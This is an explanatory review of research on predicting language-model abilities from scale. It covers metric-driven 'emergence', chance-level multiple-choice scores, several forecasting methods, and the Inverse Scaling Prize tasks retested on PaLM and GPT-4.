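| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error in Hu and colleagues' abstract is the smallest of four. The Emoji Movie result has a larger error but may be more interesting. The task is to name a film from a row of emojis, and Wei and colleagues list it among the abilities that emerged only with PaLM. PassUntil made progress on it measurable in models hundreds of times smaller.

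However, the forecasts extended only to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, and that model still failed at least 94% of the time on every task. Hu and colleagues did not show that a curve fitted to such low success rates can predict when a model will become reliable. Their method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model can pass by guessing.

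Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which models improved faster than the power law predicts. They tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, −log(pass rate) fell by a growing factor with each increase in model size, so a forecaster who fitted the usual formula to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models did not pass once in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves.

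Multiplying steps together can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows its own power law, the whole task's pass rate improves at a constant pace or slows down, because the slowest-improving step comes to set the pace. They suggest a large model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that one which improves quickly with size overtakes the one small models rely on. A two-part curve based on this idea fitted the results better, but they used only 20 questions per task and did not look inside the models to check the idea. If it is right, small models may show no sign of the method a larger one will use.

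### Whether a smooth score is a forecast

Many researchers objected to partial credit because people need the whole answer to be right. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo defends partial credit, and the article gives the example of 100 + 278, where an answer of 376 seems much better than −9.34. Wei replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Edit distance is also an odd measure of closeness. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

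The objection is right about usefulness. A calculator that improves from 3% to 95% accuracy goes from worthless to possibly worth having, and that change is real even if p rose smoothly throughout. A forecaster can still use p if there is a way to convert it into the score that matters.

A more serious complaint is that Schaeffer and colleagues explained the jumps only after they had happened. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with loss, which improved before the scores did but did not indicate the model size at which the scores would rise. With about 40 metrics to choose from, someone who already knows the outcome can probably find one that gives a smooth curve. Forecasters have to name the measure and the conversion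 in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

GPT-3's results suggest roughly how accurate such a forecast might have been. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 8% of three-digit sums correctly. Suppose a large enough test had found a rate of 1% for the next smaller version, with 6.7 billion parameters. Fitting OpenAI's formula to these two points and extending it to the compute of the largest version gives a forecast of 79%. The actual score was 80%. If the smaller version's rate had been 0.5%, the forecast would have been 88%.

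The most famous jump in the literature might therefore have been predictable from two low scores. This is suggestive at best, since the 1% is a guess and the calculation was done years after the event. The calculation also depends on the 8%. A forecaster with only the versions below 6 billion parameters would have had to measure rates far below 1%, and a small error in those rates would have changed the forecast greatly.

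### Digits that depend on one another

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that digits are not independent. A model that forgets to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once, and some sums are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every digit right on half of the sums and 60% of the digits right on the other half. Its average p is 0.8, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 33%. The true score would be 54%, because the mistakes are concentrated in the harder sums.

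The argument does not require the tokens to be independent. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole correct answer is the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. If these probabilities rise gradually, their product will rise steeply late on. If a model instead suddenly learned to carry digits, many of these probabilities would jump together, and so would any sensible measure of its arithmetic. The choice of metric cannot settle whether the underlying probabilities change gradually, because that depends on the model.

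Forecasting from short sums to long ones is a bigger problem because p, the accuracy per digit, changes with the length of the sum. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest version scored 80% on three-digit addition, 26% on four-digit and 9% on five-digit. Its accuracy per digit therefore fell from about 0.93 to 0.71 to 0.62. If p had stayed at its three-digit value, the five-digit score would have been about 70%. The formula failed badly here at forecasting hard sums from easy ones, though it may work well from a small model to a large one on sums of the same length.

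Research on the inner workings of later models gives a possible reason. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned one general procedure for adding numbers of different lengths, up to nine digits. Such a model can be good at three-digit sums without having most of what it needs for five-digit ones. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that four models that added almost perfectly processed different digit positions separately, including those that read several digits as a single token. That makes it more reasonable to treat an answer as a set of separate steps.

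### What remains of the dispute

Schaeffer stated the conclusion more strongly in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* than in the paper, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerned the cases reported so far.

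Later experiments support that caution. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others, who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Models learned almost none of the facts below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, and learned them quickly above it. The loss, a continuous measure, changed just as sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, but these include properties such as word length and are weak evidence of whether a model can do a task.

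Random variation in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained on addition, with only the random seed varying at each size, and tested on longer sums than they had seen. Models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, so following a single seed from size to size could show either a smooth curve or a sudden leap. Berti and colleagues add that the chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size, and that in a related experiment with larger models the groups were still visible under a continuous score. The leaps were real, but the size at which they appeared was partly random. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so at best they can forecast its odds of success.

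Sun and Wang, by contrast, found no sharp transition with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. They compared 1,186 public models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on the other six. But those models differ widely in training, and if each family improved suddenly at a different size, the average would still look gradual.

Berti and colleagues therefore hold that continuous metrics smooth out some of the reported jumps but not others. The shape of a curve may also not settle whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whom Berti and colleagues follow, would call an ability emergent only if researchers could explain it by a new and simpler mechanism inside the model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that people debating metrics overlook what emergence is. Finding such a mechanism might one day let forecasters anticipate an ability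 earlier than any test score would, but they cannot predict when an ability will emerge from a definition of emergence alone.

The metric argument shows that an exact-match score of zero is very weak evidence that a model is making no progress. Forecasters can address this by scoring the parts of the answer as well as the whole, using enough questions or attempts to detect rare successes, and deciding beforehand how to convert the results into the final score. The argument does not show that the parts will keep improving smoothly, or that a conversion that works for short sums will work for long ones.

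The model size at which an ability appears also varies. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got every sum right in the simple addition test of *Modular Arithmetic*, although it is smaller than the GPT-3 version that scored 8% on three-digit sums. Since then, developers have also given models time to reason before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports exact-match scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the first 15 significant digits of each answer. On multiplication, GPT-5 scored 14% with minimal reasoning and 98% with maximal reasoning. If every answer had 15 equally hard digits, its error rate per digit would have fallen from about 12% to 0.15%, so the change is large by either metric. A forecast based on training compute alone would have given the same score for both settings.

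## Why multiple-choice scores stay at chance and then rise

The exact-match argument explains jumps on tasks that require a long answer. It does not explain the jumps on tests where the model only picks one of four letters, which are among the clearest. The best known of these tests is MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to professional accounting. Small models score about 25%, no better than guessing, even as they get better at predicting text. Beyond a certain point, scores climb steeply, and leading models now answer most of the questions correctly. Researchers still disagree about why scores stayed flat for so long and whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

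### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used 12 benchmarks to test copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on the same mixture of text. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss. For most benchmarks, the models' scores did not fall on one curve when plotted against compute.

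On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. A loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of 9, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens. All 28 smaller models scored close to chance on these four benchmarks, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

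The multiple-choice format alone does not explain the flat stretch, because scores on RACE, which also uses multiple-choice exam questions, improved from the start. RACE questions are about a passage included in the prompt, whereas MMLU questions require outside knowledge. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference in difficulty between the two tests matters.

They then tested the claim that jumps come from the scoring rule. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score (lower is better). Models still began to do better than guessing at about the same loss. The Brier score had started to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that this can happen without any knowledge of the answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average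 Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model scores much better even though neither knows any answers, so only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

Du and colleagues suspect that this also explains some results in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in which the Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on those tasks, but the estimate depends on a guess about how the 2023 paper scaled its scores.

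This is good evidence that a harsh scoring rule does not cause every jump. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because Du and colleagues used continuous measures only on the two exam benchmarks. GSM8K requires several correct steps and an exact final answer, so compounding errors could still explain its flat stretch.

The main difficulty is that forecasters can see the threshold only after a model has crossed it. They also cannot apply the figure of 2.2 to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The shape of the rise varies too. In their survey of downstream tasks, Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on MMLU and found that scores improved in both, but with very different curves and amounts of noise.

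Researchers also disagree about whether equal loss means equal ability. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models could outscore larger ones on C-Eval at the same training loss. On GSM8K, scores at a given loss depended on how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, changed during training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data have equal abilities at equal loss, even if their designs differ. Xu and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the two findings conflict. A threshold measured with one training recipe may be wrong for another.

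### From probabilities to a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which multiple-choice scores become hard to predict. They used five families of public models and 12 benchmarks. Scoring a question takes four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
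2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Discard everything except the listed options, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. Give a mark of 1 if the right option has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

After each step, Schaeffer and colleagues correlated the result on each question with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step left rank correlations unchanged because it doesn't change the order of the models. After the third step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced the correlations further. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

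The third step does so much damage because it brings in the wrong options. In this invented example, two models give the right option the same probability:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong options | 10%, 5%, 5% | 50%, 5%, 5% |
| Any other text | 60% | 20% |
| Right option after rescaling | 50% | 25% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

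Both models have a loss of 1.61 on the right answer, so a forecaster who predicted that loss perfectly would still not know which model gets the question right. Even the rescaled probability doesn't always determine whether a model answers correctly. With four options, a model is always correct if it gives the right option more than 50%, and never correct if it gives it less than 25%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right option 40% is correct if it gives each wrong option 20%, but not if it gives a single wrong option the remaining 60%.

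Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute grew. Suppose a small model gives each of the four letters a probability of 1%, because it hasn't learned that a letter should come next, while a larger one gives each letter 24%. The loss on the right letter falls from 4.6 to 1.4, but both models still give the right letter no more probability than the wrong ones. A measure based only on the right answer's probability can therefore improve over a wide range of compute while accuracy stays at chance.

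This helps reconcile the metric argument with the threshold that Du and colleagues found. Du and colleagues' continuous measures compare the listed options, so they can stay flat while the unscaled probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the Brier score does not restore the predictability lost in the third step.

Schaeffer and colleagues' correlations probably make whole benchmarks look less predictable than they are, since some of the noise in scores on individual questions cancels out over thousands of questions. They reply that shifts between wrong options do not simply cancel, because their effect depends on whether a wrong option is close to overtaking the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they did not try it. Such forecasts may be difficult, because the probabilities of the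 wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

### Learning to answer with a letter

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment on how models learn the answer format of MMLU. The researchers took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored close to 0% because they did not produce a valid answer. At 10%, the models split into one group near 0% and another at or above chance (25%). Above 20%, all 80 models scored around chance or better. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU text.

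The two groups also appeared in the loss, so a pass-or-fail scoring rule did not create the split. The experiment is artificial, since resetting the last layers makes a model relearn something it already knew. But it suggests that part of the rise on MMLU comes from learning to answer in the right form, and that randomness affects when a small model learns this. Scoring that compares only the four listed options would miss this kind of progress, because a model that never writes a letter on its own would still get about 25%.

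Developers can partly avoid the problem by choosing different tests for small models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its developers looked for benchmarks and measures on which small models already showed a signal, then used a set of them, called the "Easy" suite, to choose training data. This gives them a trend to work with, but the best data for the easy suite may not be the best for harder tests.

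### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes on individual questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the right option after rescaling. A perfect answer scores 0, and giving the right option 25% scores −0.56. To measure a question's difficulty, they averaged this score over all models below the point at which accuracy on the whole benchmark took off.

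As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. Until accuracy took off, these opposite movements roughly cancelled out, so the average score hardly changed. Accuracy took off at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

Three Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters, show both patterns. On an easy question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" rose with model size from 37% to 71% and then fell to 32%. On a hard question about impact craters, the probability of the right option fell from 17% to 2% and then rose to 14%.

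For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a misleading shortcut. One question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, and small models gave the right option an average probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to an option that would be right without the word "doesn't", but they also gave 29% to another wrong option, which missing the negation doesn't explain. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, an effect seen in other neural networks, in which error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

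Sorting the questions by the small models' scores may also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose a model has no information about the answer but puts 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others. It scores −0.09 if its preferred option is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Questions on which small models favored the right option by luck would go in the easy group, and those on which they favored a wrong one would go in the hard group. If somewhat larger models became less confident and gave every option 25%, they would score −0.56 on both groups, so performance would seem to worsen on the easy questions and improve on the hard ones. The Pythia answers fit this explanation. On the crater question, the 160-million model put 82% on a wrong option, while the 1-billion model put no more than 36% on any option. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another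 would help distinguish the two explanations.

The pattern also depends on the task and the measure. Wu and Lo found it to varying degrees on six tasks with sudden jumps, but not on three where accuracy improved steadily. Without the rescaling step, the reversals disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked. When they measured accuracy instead, scores on the hardest questions fell to near zero and stayed there, without a clear U-shape.

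### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

Wu and Lo used the pattern to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They divide the questions into easy, medium and hard, and use only models below the take-off point. They fit one curve to the scores on easy questions and another to the scores on hard questions, extend both to larger models, and average the two curves. They then convert the averaged score into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the small models.

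Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with the usual S-shaped curve for accuracy on three tasks. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise. On a multiple-choice arithmetic test, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich captured. They made the comparison mainly with graphs, so it is hard to say how large the errors were.

The method also requires choices that are easier to make in hindsight. Wu and Lo fitted polynomials of degree 5 to the easy questions and degree 2 to the hard ones, because these degrees matched the shapes they had observed. A degree-2 curve that has turned upwards must keep rising, so some of the predicted rise comes from the choice of curve. The forecasts were poor with degree 7 for the easy questions, or with degree 4 or 6 for the hard ones.

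Wu and Lo also identified the take-off point by eye, from a graph that included the larger models. For MMLU, it was about 3 × 10^22 operations of training compute. The degree-5 forecast for MMLU failed when they left out models within the last third or so below that point. A forecaster who doesn't know where the take-off point is can't tell whether the available models are close enough to it. The method is also limited to multiple-choice tests unless someone finds a suitable continuous measure for other tasks.

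### Finetuning small models to bring the rise forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created a signal in small models that showed none. Finetuning means training a finished model further, here on examples of the task in question. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned models also stay near chance and then improve, but that they start improving at a higher loss, when the underlying model is weaker. The more examples they used, the earlier the improvement began. (They also found that the bend on MMLU and CommonsenseQA remained under a continuous measure, which supports Du and colleagues.)

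Their method describes the score with two straight lines:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then describe how E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. A forecaster finetunes small models on different numbers of examples, fits all the constants together, and extends the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The result is a prediction of the loss at which models will leave chance without any finetuning.

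Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They fitted the curve to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To see how far ahead the method could predict, they repeated the fit, leaving out more of the later copies each time.

| Task | Furthest successful forecast (multiple of compute) |
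|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, these forecasts would give about a year's notice on MMLU and between five and six months on CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a much larger increase in compute, a factor of 1,000. But unlike OpenAI's method, finetuning can give a forecast while scores from ordinary prompting are still at chance.

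The researchers counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which can be a wide margin. In another experiment, they estimated that a difference of 0.15 separated Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion, though among smaller models the same difference in loss corresponds to a smaller increase in size. On GSM8K, one forecast from an intermediate distance narrowly failed even though one from further away succeeded. The method also predicts only when scores will start to rise, not how high they will go.

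The estimate of 325 billion parameters came from a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of them on the first attempt. After finetuning the models, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no Llama 2 model that large existed. The largest Llama 3 model isn't a conclusive test of the forecast because it was trained on different data.

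Finetuning also requires examples of the task, which are easy to collect for school mathematics but harder to collect for an ability that no model has yet shown. Snell and colleagues add that finetuning on one task may be less effective for AI agents, which must combine many skills.

### Grouping questions by how they improve

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task scores reliably as a challenge, even with carefully chosen measures. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance, who also sorted questions by difficulty, made one of the more accurate forecasts so far. They trained nine models with the same design and data mixture, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest, which had 70 billion parameters.

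They had each small model attempt every question 100 times, and grouped questions whose pass rates changed in a similar way as models grew. To each group they fitted a version of OpenAI's formula:

pass rate = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a / C^b − c)

Here C is compute, g is the score from guessing, and c represents failures that remain at any model size. The method discards groups with no usable trend, predicts the score on the remaining questions, and converts it into a score for the whole benchmark.

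Over eight benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 1.6 percentage points on average and 2.7 at most, while a single curve fitted directly to each benchmark was off by 3.1 on average. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the forecast was off by 1.4 points, compared with 5.6 for a forecast from loss. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with Slice-and-Sandwich or finetuning. Their small models' pass rates rose steadily with size on most questions. The reversals that Wu and Lo found among models from many developers may therefore be less common within a single model family.

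Reusing the groups to forecast a model with a different design raised the average error to 3.1 points, and the error on one programming benchmark was 8.1 points. The method's last step, which goes from the predictable questions to the whole benchmark, also uses results from existing models, which can include large ones from other developers. For an ability that no model has yet shown, a forecaster would have no such results, and perhaps no group of questions with a trend to extend.

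## The Inverse Scaling Prize and trends that reversed

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, although forecasters usually assume they will do at least as well. This pattern is called inverse scaling. Extending such a trend means predicting that the next model will do worse still, and for several of the best-known examples that prediction soon proved wrong.

### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

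McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models perform worse. They expected some to exist because language models learn to predict human text, which is different from doing what a user asks, so getting better at prediction could make some behavior worse.

Entrants submitted a task of at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organizers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by choosing questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong. Because anyone can create inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as right, the organizers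 paid people to answer a sample of the questions. On every winning task, these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, and included some with extra training to follow instructions. They ranged from 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters and from about 4 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^23 operations of training compute, a factor of more than 100,000. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes. The organizers gave no higher prizes, largely because the entries did not show convincingly that failure would matter in the real world.

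| Task | What the model must do | Proposed cause of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Memorized text |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Memorized text |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | Memorized text |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it | Memorized text |
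| Modus Tollens | Judge whether a logical argument is valid | Flaws in training data |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Easier distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Easier distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Easier distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help answer a question | Easier distractor task |
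| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that mostly share one answer | Misleading examples |

In ten of the tasks, the model chooses between listed answers. Prompt Injection instead measures the model's loss on the correct continuation.

### Four proposed causes

Memo Trap shows how memorized text can override an instruction. In one question, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". A larger model has learned the saying better, so it gives more probability to "fonder". Accuracy fell as models got larger in almost every model family.

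McKenzie and colleagues attribute inverse scaling on only one winning task, Modus Tollens, to models imitating flaws in their training data. For example, the model is told that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It must say whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong, and their mistakes are presumably in the training text. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. This is weak evidence about logic because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A small model that always answers yes would score 100%, so the drop may show only that larger models have a different default answer.

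Each NeQA question contains an easier one. For example, a model has to complete the statement that a beagle is *not* a type of something, choosing between "dog" and "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format and answer almost at random. Larger ones seem to identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong answer, "dog".

Finally, even correct solved examples in a prompt can mislead a model. In the clearest case, Hindsight Neglect, they make a mid-sized model do worse than a small one.

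### Hindsight Neglect, bet by bet

Each prompt in Hindsight Neglect describes ten bets and says whether the person was right to take each one, then asks about an eleventh. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, the average gain or loss if someone took the same bet many times. These are two of the examples and a final question:

| Bet | Expected value | What happened | Right to bet? | Did the bettor win? |
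|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No | No |
| Example: 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes | Yes |
| Question: 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No | Yes |

In all ten examples, the last two columns agree. A model can therefore match every example by checking whether the bettor won, without looking at the odds. In the final question, the columns always disagree, so this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

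A small model that can neither weigh the odds nor spot the shortcut will guess and score about 50%. Suppose a larger model weighs the odds on a share v of the questions, uses the shortcut on a share s, and guesses on the rest. Then

score = 50% + (v − s) / 2

If this model uses the shortcut on 60% of the questions and never weighs the odds, it scores 20%. It does worse on the test than the small model because it is better at finding a pattern in the examples. Under the formula, models that behave very differently can also get the same middling score. A model that scores 45% might be guessing almost every time, or it might weigh the odds on 45% of the questions and use the shortcut on the other 55%.

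### The retest with PaLM

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on all eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, for which it gives loss.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Label in the retest |
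|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
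| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

The largest model scored 88.3% on Hindsight Neglect, although a forecaster who had only the two smallest models' scores would have expected larger models to score close to zero.

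Wei and colleagues count six tasks as U-shaped, the pattern that Wu and Lo later found on hard exam questions. McKenzie and colleagues report that performance started to improve on seven. The extra task is almost certainly Repetitive Algebra, on which PaLM improved at every step. This reversed the trend from the contest, where several model families had got worse, but PaLM's own curve is not U-shaped. The labels also involve some judgment. Wei and colleagues call the trend on Prompt Injection inverse, even though the loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 at the largest size.

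Either count makes the recovery sound more complete than it was. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still scored below the smallest. It beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks, which were Hindsight Neglect, Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra. On three of the U-shaped tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, the whole decline occurred between the two smallest models. The smallest was an extra model trained on 40 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 780 billion. PaLM alone would be weak evidence that scores on these tasks fall before they rise, but scores also fall in other model families.

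The direction of a trend also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, all four inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, the largest model's score on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%, and models of every size scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. But the smallest model's score on Memo Trap fell from 54.6% to 4.5%. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which now required models to write out an exactly matching answer instead of choosing from a list.

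### GPT-4 and declines during training

GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect even more sharply. Accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. OpenAI gave this reversal as an example of how hard some abilities are to predict. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as the earlier models. A change in training could have caused the jump as easily as a change in size.

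OpenAI also shared GPT-4's results on other prize tasks with the organizers. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. It would therefore also have been wrong to predict from Hindsight Neglect that GPT-4 would reverse all of these trends.

A decline between models of different sizes may have a cause other than size. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, avoided this problem by following single models through training. They tested the eight Pythia models at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens, on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse at some stage on eight of the twelve tests. The evidence was clear for five: both versions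 of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. On these five, larger models also lost accuracy faster during training.

The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. In the contest, scores on Hindsight Neglect fell below chance at around 10^22, and the PaLM model that scored 20% used 3.7 × 10^22. So the decline appeared at a similar amount of compute in several families. It is harder to determine how much compute the recovery requires, because the Pythia models stop before the range in which PaLM improved.

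On the Resisting Correction task, only the largest Pythia model got worse during training, after having been among the best. Testing a model once during training can therefore be misleading about the finished model, even if the training otherwise stays the same. McKenzie and colleagues saw the trend on the same task reverse more than once while Anthropic's largest model was being trained.

### Does the distractor account predict reversals?

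Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task combines the real task with an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. In their account, small models can do neither, mid-sized models can do only the easier one, and the largest can do the real one. Competence at the easier task comes first and hides early progress on the real one.

For example, suppose a question has two options, and the logistic curve describes both tasks, with a difficulty of 0 for the distractor and 4 for the real task. A model answers correctly when it can do the real task, wrongly when it can do only the distractor, and at random when it can do neither.

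| Ability | Can do the distractor task | Can do the real task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 18% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 51% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 88% |

As ability rises from 0 to 2, the share of questions on which the model can do the real task rises from 2% to 12%, but its score falls from 27% to 18%. Both underlying abilities improve smoothly throughout. The scores closely resemble PaLM's on Hindsight Neglect, but a close match is easy to produce when two difficulties and five abilities can be chosen freely.

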